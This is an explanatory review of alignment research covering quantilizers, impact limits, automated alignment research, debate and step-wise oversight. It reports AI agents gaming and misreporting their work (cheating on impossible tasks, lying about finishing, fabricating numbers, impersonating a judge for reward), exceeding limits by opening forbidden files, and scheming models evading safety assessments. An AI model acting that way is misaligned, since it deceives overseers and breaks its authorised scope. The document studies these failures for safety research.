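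Long tasks also weaken the bound. A system that makes ten decisions in a row, each from the top 10%, can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as a person to make a particular sequence of decisions. Each step might look fairly normal even though nobody would ever carry out the whole sequence. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when making repeated choices.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. He divides the true reward into the explicit part that the designer wrote down and an unstated part, which people convey by demonstrating the task. If the demonstrations lose no more than k on average through the unstated part, then for a quantilizer

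average true reward ≥ average explicit reward − k/q.

With k = 0.2 and q = 0.1, for example, the true reward can fall short of the explicit reward by at most 2. This version holds only if the unstated part is never positive, so that the explicit reward may overrate an action but never underrate it. Otherwise, the demonstrations might look acceptable on average only because hidden merits in some offset hidden faults in others. If the people who fill the cauldron slowly also mop the floor, for instance, selecting the fastest would discard the mopping and keep the spills. If the unstated part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the whole range of demonstrations has any guarantee.

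Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards.

| Task | What the explicit reward measured | What the reward maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Making a robot hop forward | How far it leaned forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
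| Video pinball | The game's score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximiser on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. They did slightly worse than imitation at pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied, perhaps because they only approximated the ideal quantilizer and learned from just 380 recorded games. The tests are therefore better evidence for learning from human demonstrations than for picking the highest-scoring ones.

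### Specifying low impact or learning what people approve of

Impact penalties and quantilizers are both meant to limit a system without giving it a full account of what people want. In comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether this makes the problem easier.

Yudkowsky thought that limiting a task probably makes it easier for an AI to do safely. For example, a system might make a burrito with few side effects without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He would tell it to avoid needless changes and report any large ones it expects, so that a person could check them. It would sometimes avoid harmless changes or ask unnecessary questions, but it wouldn't need a complete understanding of harm. He thought it more likely than not that an AI that decides for itself what is good in the long term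 would be much harder to build safely.

Christiano preferred an agent that learns which actions its user would approve of. He thought avoiding needless changes was one of many things a user would care about, so the agent could learn it along with the rest. He doubted that a system could carry out instructions well without predicting its user well, and he saw little hope for a rule against harm that didn't depend on what the user would call harmful.

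Christiano supported this with a thought experiment in which a task-directed AI that is safe when it consults people is changed to ask them only occasionally. The rest of the time, it predicts their answer and acts as though they had given it. He argued that the new system can fail catastrophically only if the original would have, or if it makes a wrong prediction. With sensible users, he thought, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe. A system needn't understand all of human ethics to predict that its user won't give an instruction that would get the user killed.

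The change would also save a lot of work. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, people have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. They may need advice from other AI systems to decide well, and those systems must also refer decisions of their own to people. If each decision led to three more, five rounds would turn one decision into 243.

Yudkowsky largely accepted the argument if the predictions are accurate, but he didn't expect the first such systems to predict people that well. In one of his examples, a person can look into ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, but it contains white ones. The mistake is reasonable given what the AI has seen, but absurd to anyone who can see the balls. He thought human values might contain similar surprises, and he saw this as a reason to keep asking people.

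He also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of raising an essential objection in each round. A system that always predicts the most likely response will predict silence every time and be right in 99% of rounds. But over a hundred independent rounds, a real person would have a 63% chance of objecting at least once. Predicting responses in proportion to their probability would fix this case, but not if the system underestimates the chance of an objection.

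His deeper objection was that a system searching for plans people would approve might find one that would kill them but that they would approve by mistake. The system would have predicted their approval correctly, so better predictions wouldn't help. Christiano had argued only that a system that works with constant human involvement could work with much less. He agreed that this was one step of many, and that a system might make terrible predictions if it believed it was in a simulation.

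In the comments on the pink cars, Christiano called it an empirical question which parts of the problem a system could learn, and noted that hand-written rules have a poor record compared with learning. Yudkowsky replied that the answer might come too late, because a method can work on simple systems and fail the first time it matters. One commenter described a robot that had learned to recognise when a block was in a slot, but then held the block where it only appeared on camera to be in the slot. Adding data on the robot's joint positions seems to have fixed the problem. Christiano could cite this repair in support of his view, though Yudkowsky could reply that somebody had to notice the failure first.

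Today's language models are closer to Christiano's approach, since they learn from people's judgements and have no explicit measure of impact. They also predict ordinary approval better than Yudkowsky seems to have expected of early systems. But METR found that models cheated on tasks while showing that they could predict users wouldn't want it, so accurate predictions didn't guarantee that the models acted on them. Some models also learn to make unfinished work look finished, which is a mild version of Yudkowsky's concern about plans that win approval by mistake.

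### Agents without a written objective

The cauldron argument applies less directly to current agents than to the broom, because a language model that repairs software doesn't calculate an expected score for every possible plan and carry out the best. Ryan Greenblatt complained that such agents often stopped early and claimed to have finished, whereas Mickey's broom wouldn't stop. But Taylor and colleagues warn that many AI systems are mild optimisers only because they lack resources and ability, so developers can rely on this mildness less as the systems improve.

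Current agents also go beyond what their users allow. Tang and colleagues found that coding agents broke constraints that developers had stated. The job usually has an end, such as a working program, but the agents exceed their limits in how they get there.

Someone who hands over a task therefore has to set its scope as well as its goal. The scope is the systems, resources and actions that the task authorises. For a small software repair, the goal and scope might look like this:

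| Part of the specification | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the invoice page show the correct total |
| Authorised | Read the project's code, edit the invoice page and run the tests |
| Only with permission | Install new software or change another page |
| Forbidden | Open customers' records or change the live website |

Written limits work only if the agent follows them. In the Terminal Bench experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes opened the planted files despite an explicit ban. Access controls, such as withholding the password for the customers' records, don't depend on the agent's cooperation. But they can have gaps, and restricting access to files prevented only some of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark.

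Developers might also limit what a system can do. Arbital's *Limited AGI* recommends preventing a dangerous search rather than running it and hoping for a safe answer. This is difficult with a general system because it has no separate module for thinking about cars that developers could weaken without affecting what it knows about planes. An agent that is good at repairing login systems probably also understands their weaknesses. More resources and ability are useful for almost any goal, so a limit has to hold even when many parts of the system work against it at once.

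These limits are more useful the less access a task needs. An assistant that orders lunch needs only one calendar, a list of caterers and £200, while an agent that maintains a company's software needs permission to change many of the things it could break.

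## Research and development whose results are hard to check

Suppose a company asks an AI system to develop a drug for a kidney disease. The company can limit the system's budget and access, but it can't describe the drug it wants, because nobody knows yet what would work. The first goal might be to block a protein that is common in diseased kidneys. If experiments show that the protein results from the disease rather than causing it, the goal has to change. Patients may need to take the drug for years before anyone knows whether it helps. Until then, the company has to judge the system's reasoning, which may take as much expertise as producing it.

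Experts often disagree when they judge research. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Small changes in the wording of an open-ended goal can also have large effects. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chooses its own question and writes a paper about it. In development runs, the kind of research the agent produced shifted with the one or two sentences that set the research area.

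### Three kinds of research

Some research is much easier to judge than a half-finished drug programme. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of work | Example | How people evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a number ("number go up") | Training a model to predict internet text more accurately | They read the score |
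| Empirical science | Finding out which internal parts of a language model produce a certain behaviour | They interpret the results, make predictions and run more experiments |
| Conceptual research | Deciding whether a strategy for building superintelligence safely is sound | They think and argue |

Empirical science depends on judgements about whether an experiment was well designed, what its result means and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of making these judgements because experiments and mathematics correct many of their mistakes. Progress is harder in fields that have less of either. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, for example, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

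In conceptual research, people can't check their conclusions against an observed answer. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements persist much longer than in the empirical sciences. Conceptual questions can become empirical, though. For example, ideas about deceptive AI were once purely theoretical, but researchers can now test some of them on real models.

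Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is empirical and about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology. He would automate that part first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual part. He expects companies to help, because poor evaluation also holds back profitable uses of AI, but warns that their solutions may come too late.

He also points out that people rarely judge research by its content alone. A reader trusts a physics textbook partly because its authors were probably trying to get things right. Evidence that an AI system is trying to get things right is harder to find, so its work needs closer inspection than a colleague's.

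### Goals that are easy to measure

Measurement affects which goals people pursue and how well they pursue them. Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that AI could cause a slow catastrophe by making people much better at getting what they can measure, while they fall behind on more important goals that are harder to measure.

A system can pursue an easily measured goal by trying many things and keeping whatever scores well, but when a goal is hard to measure, someone has to work out in advance which actions would help. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal. A health service could use it to shorten waiting lists within months, but would need decades to learn whether the changes helped people live healthier lives.

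Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first, improve their proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the systems become more complex, people may no longer understand them well enough to correct them. People would then have to rely on trial and error for the corrections too, which requires another measurable goal.

This argument describes how things could fail and is not a forecast. In the discussion of the essay, Christiano said he thought people would more likely than not align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. One reader replied that AI could also improve human reasoning, which would help with the goals that are hard to measure. That depends on whether people can tell good reasoning from persuasive reasoning. Greenblatt observed that models oversell work that is hard to check, which is a small reason to doubt that people can.

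### How a safety assessment could be wrong without anyone noticing

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that depends heavily on judging research. Developers would use AI agents to work out how to align the next generation of AI, use that generation to align the one after it, and gradually hand over more of the work to AI. At each step, people and agents would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

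The paper assumes that the agents doing the research aren't sabotaging it. It argues that the assessment could still be confident and badly wrong.

Testing a very capable model by deploying it is too dangerous, so researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests, examinations of a model's internal workings, and experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the very capable model.

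Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and they cite the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. This example shows that experts can share a mistaken belief for a long time, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

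The next premise concerns how people combine evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that they all miss the model if it is. The chance of missing it is then

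0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.10,

or about a hundred times higher. None of the studies has to contain a mistake for this to happen. Each could describe its own uncertainty correctly, and the assessment would still be wrong because it treated them as independent.

Studies can share weaknesses because they use the same methods, were approved by the same kind of reviewer, or came from copies of one model. Some of these links are easy to see, but others may appear only when a new model can do something that many earlier studies had ruled out. Choosing a few key studies would simplify the calculation, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its judgement about which studies matter.

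Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find:

| Reason | How it hides errors |
|---|---|
| Training for approval | Training discourages mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining ones tend to be those they miss |
| Unfamiliar mistakes | An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do |
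| Shared origins | Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes |
| Volume | Agents produce more work than people can review carefully |
| Arguments beyond human understanding | Reviewers can't find a mistake in reasoning they can't follow |

The final premise is that alignment researchers can't rely on later results to correct their mistakes. Physicists have recovered from many bad ideas because experiments exposed them, but psychologists have found this harder because their hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do alignment research reliably the first time, and that training them on human approval won't be enough.

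The premises about proxies and shared errors are convincing, and they apply to human researchers as well. There is less evidence that AI errors will be harder to find than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing a task in 29% of samples. But researchers caught these failures, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They don't estimate how likely a disastrous assessment is.

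Research done by AI could be easier to audit than research done by humans, because software can record every step, but developers don't yet make full use of this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them built for work on AI itself. The developers of 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

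### When the decisive test is dangerous

Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how directly a test measures success and how safe it is. An AI trained to make money could start with a virtual account, move on to a real one and eventually try to raise the value of a whole company. Each step is more informative and riskier than the last, but even a careless company might survive long enough to learn from several failures.

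Other fields have similar trade-offs.

| Goal | Safer, less direct test | More direct test | If the direct test goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profitable trading system | Virtual money | Real money | The owner loses money and can usually try again |
| A stronger engine part | A computer simulation | Running a prototype until it fails | The prototype breaks |
| A new drug | Cells in a dish | A trial in patients | Some patients suffer or die, and doctors stop the trial |
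| An aligned superintelligent system | Tests on weaker models | Deployment | There may be no second attempt |

Much of the argument about safety assessments also applies to drug design. Cells and mice are proxies for patients, and several encouraging mouse studies can all mislead if the disease works differently in people. A system trained to impress reviewers could learn to make a weak drug look promising. But the result of a clinical trial doesn't depend on how persuasive reviewers found the research, so trials expose many errors before millions of people take the drug.

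Drug trials can miss rare side effects. One that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of never appearing in a trial of 3,000 people, yet it would harm about 100 of the first million patients. Doctors could still notice the harm and withdraw the drug. That would be terrible for those patients, but people could correct the mistake, which might not be possible after a superintelligent system took over.

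Physical experiments also need someone to interpret them. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned how it had identified them. The robots had mixed and heated real substances, but the claim of success also depended on analysing the products correctly. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated the agent's work.

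The argument's strength therefore depends less on the field than on whether people can contain the first serious mistake. It is much weaker for most engineering and drug design than for aligning superintelligence, because people can usually test a design on a small scale and survive its failure. It is stronger when a failure would spread or be impossible to reverse, as with an engineered organism that reproduces in the wild and that its designers can't recall.

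Even for alignment, much depends on how well lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. If they carry over well, developers can make most of their mistakes on models too weak to do much damage, and Carlsmith's comparison with ordinary science looks reasonable. If a more capable model behaves in new ways, years of successful tests on weaker models may be poor evidence of how it will behave. Griffin considers this one of the main disagreements about whether automated alignment research can keep up with AI capabilities.

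### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Agents can already do some alignment research well when they have a good measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception, reward hacking and telling users what they want to hear. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and shared their results. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.

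The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.8, when 1 is perfect, closes 60% of the gap. The researchers combined these percentages across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. This gave agents a reason to improve the behaviour in general instead of specialising in one test.

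Other precautions made the score harder to game. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program evaluated the trained models. A monitor read each method's code before it ran, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability. They also kept one benchmark for each failure completely hidden from the agents.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. Results from training against only one benchmark didn't carry over, which supports using several.

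In two comparisons on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Anthropic reports that the system's agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

The agents and the human researchers weren't compared on equal terms. Twenty-eight researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also found that agents did no better when given a human idea to start from.

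The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the study's reported methods came from these attempts. However, the monitors were themselves copies of Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have missed tricks that would fool that model.

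In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a more realistic test of using one model to align a stronger one, but it still measured only failures that people already knew how to look for.

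The agents in Chen and colleagues' study succeeded, in Carlsmith's terms, at raising a number, but people had already chosen which numbers were worth raising. The study therefore can't show that agents would find a new kind of failure or recognise a bad benchmark. Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

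### Agents with an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents much less guidance about what counted as success. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, asked an agent to answer each one, and had researchers who wrote the original papers grade the results. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

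One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, as did most of Chen's automated researchers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional money for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the graders clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

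The main problem was deciding what to do after an idea failed. The agents started with ideas similar to the human authors' but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that the model contained no useful signal. Its grader called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

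The agents asked another AI model to review their drafts. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer. These results suggest a model may be able to recognise weak research that it can't fix. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the first reviewer would have recognised a good one.

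Although the agents failed, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent spent its budget too quickly, but again ran weak experiments and made no original contribution.

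Two papers are too few to support a general conclusion. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to present failed experiments as a finding. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. The study also doesn't show how much AI progress depends on this kind of research rather than on work with a clear score.

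The contrast with Chen's experiment is still informative because both used Claude Opus 4.8 to do AI research. Chen's agents got a score after each short experiment, so they could drop a bad idea early. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or had just been tested poorly. But the absence of a score probably explains only part of the difference, because improving on an untrained model is also much easier than writing a paper that a leading conference would accept.

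Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried to make open questions easier to grade. They asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and state the conditions a good one must meet. One task was to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its results become useless. An AI agent turned the scientists' answers into detailed instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 corrections.

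Nine agents were given the conditions, and each wrote one paper on each of the 15 problems. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, including one running on Claude Opus 4.8, never passed it.

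These results look worse than the honest failures that Kirgis and colleagues described, but a paper failed the integrity check if it broke even one rule. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five results that the helpers had invented or misrepresented. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers in Lee's study, including its own, so leniency toward its own papers may explain part of its lead.

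Stating the conditions made it possible to check papers on unanswered questions and exposed false claims that someone reading quickly might have believed. But as with any rubric, a paper could meet every condition and still be unimportant.

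## Splitting open-ended work into tasks that can be checked

One way to handle research that is hard to judge is to divide it into pieces that someone can check. Suppose a company wants a new city bus battery that lasts a full day's driving, survives ten years of use and doesn't catch fire. Nobody knows which materials will do this, and the company can't wait ten years before deciding what to try next.

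There are several ways to divide the project.

| Method | What it splits | Who checks what | How the pieces go back together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | The work | Tests and specialists check each product | Engineers assemble the battery and test it |
| Recursive reward modelling | The judgement | People check AI helpers, then use them to judge the design | People combine the helpers' reports into a verdict |
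| Debate | The argument for a design | A judge checks the point in dispute | The argument stands or falls with that point |
| Feedback on each step | The sequence of decisions | A test or reviewer checks each step | Each step builds on the one before |

### Many services instead of one inventor

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI needn't be a single agent with its own long-term goals. He describes a large collection of AI services, each of which does one kind of job with limited time and resources and then delivers its product. Some services develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rebuilding itself.

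The bus company could use one service to suggest materials for the electrodes, which store the charge, and another to predict how each material will behave. A third could design a cell around the best few materials, and a fourth could plan the factory. A laboratory would test sample cells. Between these jobs, people would decide which candidates to pursue and how much to spend. No single service would need access to the whole project, though each would need its own specification and check.

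Every part of a battery can pass its check and the battery can still fail. A new electrode might work with a standard electrolyte (the material that carries charge between electrodes), and a new electrolyte with standard electrodes, but the two might react together and release gas. SpecBench's hidden tests caught the same kind of fault in software. Engineers would therefore test the assembled cell, then a full pack, then a bus. These tests catch many faults, but only under the conditions somebody thought to test. A pack might be safe when new and safe on a hot day, but dangerous when it is old, hot and charging quickly.

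### Helping people judge

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides the judging instead of the work. Suppose an AI system proposes battery designs, but the company's engineers can't tell which are good. The engineers first train AI helpers on narrower jobs whose results they can judge themselves, such as estimating the fire risk or finding mistakes in a test report. The helpers then assist the engineers in comparing designs, and those comparisons are used to train the design system. That system might later help people judge something harder, such as a plan for the whole bus fleet. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a related method, iterated amplification, as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones.

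A helper's mistakes can distort the designer's training. If the fire-risk helper overlooks a rare fault, designs with that fault will score too well, and training will push the designer towards them.

In debate, a method from Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018), two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides who is right. This could greatly reduce the checking needed. Suppose the claim that the battery will last ten years rests on five other claims, each of those on five more, and so on for four levels. The bottom level has 625 claims, too many for a judge to check. But a critic only has to challenge one claim at each level, so the debate might come down to whether three months in a hot oven ages a cell as much as ten years in a bus, and the argument fails if it doesn't.

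Debate relies on the hope that an honest critic can always find the false claim, which would make lying a losing strategy. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that a lying model can win by being more convincing, and that most of the positive results come from experiments where the judge can't see the reference material. In those experiments, debate may help mainly because the debaters quote evidence from it.

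### Does debate help the judge?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate on 507 people across five experiments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

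People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. In a comparison group, where a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate helped, but people ended only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and part of the improvement may reflect their unusually low starting accuracy. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several people rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. When the second question covered a related topic instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers count this as evidence that the benefit carries over, but the increase was not statistically significant in their test.

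Debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either. In panels of identical models, minorities switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They scored the judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong answers. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when it heard only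 from the proposer. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, which matters because approving a wrong answer during training reinforces the mistake. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the bus company could test for both conditions beforehand. It could give the critic and the judge old designs with known faults, and see whether the critic finds more of the faults than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

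Debate might also work less well as AI systems improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but success in all four games fell as the stronger system improved.

### Training with a critic

The judge's task is harder in training, because the debaters learn what persuades it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward was higher when the judge accepted the solution less often.

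| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also hears a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. This is more useful because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training to avoid a decline. With the judge alone, accuracy did decline, partly because the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

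In early runs, the critic also learned the trick of writing longer and longer criticisms, and it soon won almost every exchange. A 150-word limit prevented this, but a subtle fault in a battery might take more words than that to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues had found that replies made no difference, perhaps because they had not trained their critics to win. In another test, the model learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, so an AI that knows what is wrong with a battery may still fail to persuade the person who has to approve it.

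All of this happened in mathematics, where each problem had a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when the question involves values or has no agreed answer.

### Feedback on each step

The bus company could reward its AI system only if the battery still works after ten years, but a failure wouldn't reveal which decision had been wrong. Rewarding each step provides far more information. Suppose the project has eight steps and the system gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight go right is

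0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06.

A reward for complete success would be zero in 94% of attempts, whereas feedback on each step would reveal which steps had gone wrong.

Feedback on a step can depend on its result, such as whether a battery cell still holds its charge after 500 cycles, or on a reviewer's judgement, before the step is taken, of whether it is sensible. Advance approval makes it harder for a system to get rewarded for a long plan that nobody understands, because the reward for a step doesn't count later effects that the reviewer doesn't foresee. But it also discourages plans that are better than the reviewer realises, and approval is still a proxy for what people want.

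*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) shows how often agents pass checks on individual steps without completing the whole task. The benchmark has 69 programming tasks of 5 to 15 steps, and the agent typically has two to four hours per step. One task is to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua, then update it for four later versions of the language. The agent always continues from its own code, and a hidden check grades every step. Nine models attempted each task four times.

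The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed every step in 18.5% of its attempts. Of the 69 tasks, there were 38 that no model completed. If steps failed independently, a model that passed 56.8% of them would finish an eight-step task about 1% of the time, so the failures must have been clustered. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Early mistakes could have damaged the later work, but some tasks may have been hard from beginning to end. Zeng and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations by having agents start each step from correct code.

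The agents' own reports were a poor substitute for the checks. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no problem. Steps reported this way still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps. Agents often stopped once their code passed tests they had written, but those tests repeated any misreading of the instructions. Successful agents more often compared their work with an independent reference.

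The study supports checking each step from outside, but it doesn't show that this feedback would improve agents, because the researchers used the grades only to measure the agents. The checks also took a lot of work. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, and the researchers attacked their own graders. In one attack, a program stored its answers to repeated inputs and appeared to run 194 times faster, while the legitimate reference solution ran 38 times faster.

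The steps came mostly from the history of real software, which had already gone through the same sequence of versions. A new battery has no such history, so someone has to choose the steps before anyone knows which ones lead to a working battery.

### Relying on skill to carry over

Developers could instead train an AI system on tasks they can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't check. The bus company might train a system to predict test results for existing batteries, then ask it how long a new kind of battery will last.

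Carlsmith describes a way to study whether training on tasks people can check prepares a model for tasks they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Researchers train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that training on level 2 would prepare it for level 3. But a model that has learned to produce correct answers and one that has learned to produce answers that look correct to people could do equally well at level 2, because they would differ only where people's judgement fails.

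Bowkis and colleagues make this objection with an example in which the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, a model can learn to predict their results very well and still design bad experiments. Developers can't find out how well the skill has carried over without judging the model's work on the real task, which is what they were trying to avoid. Bowkis and colleagues also reject the argument that models' success at writing shows that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to fuzzy ones. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so models could have learned it directly from human feedback.

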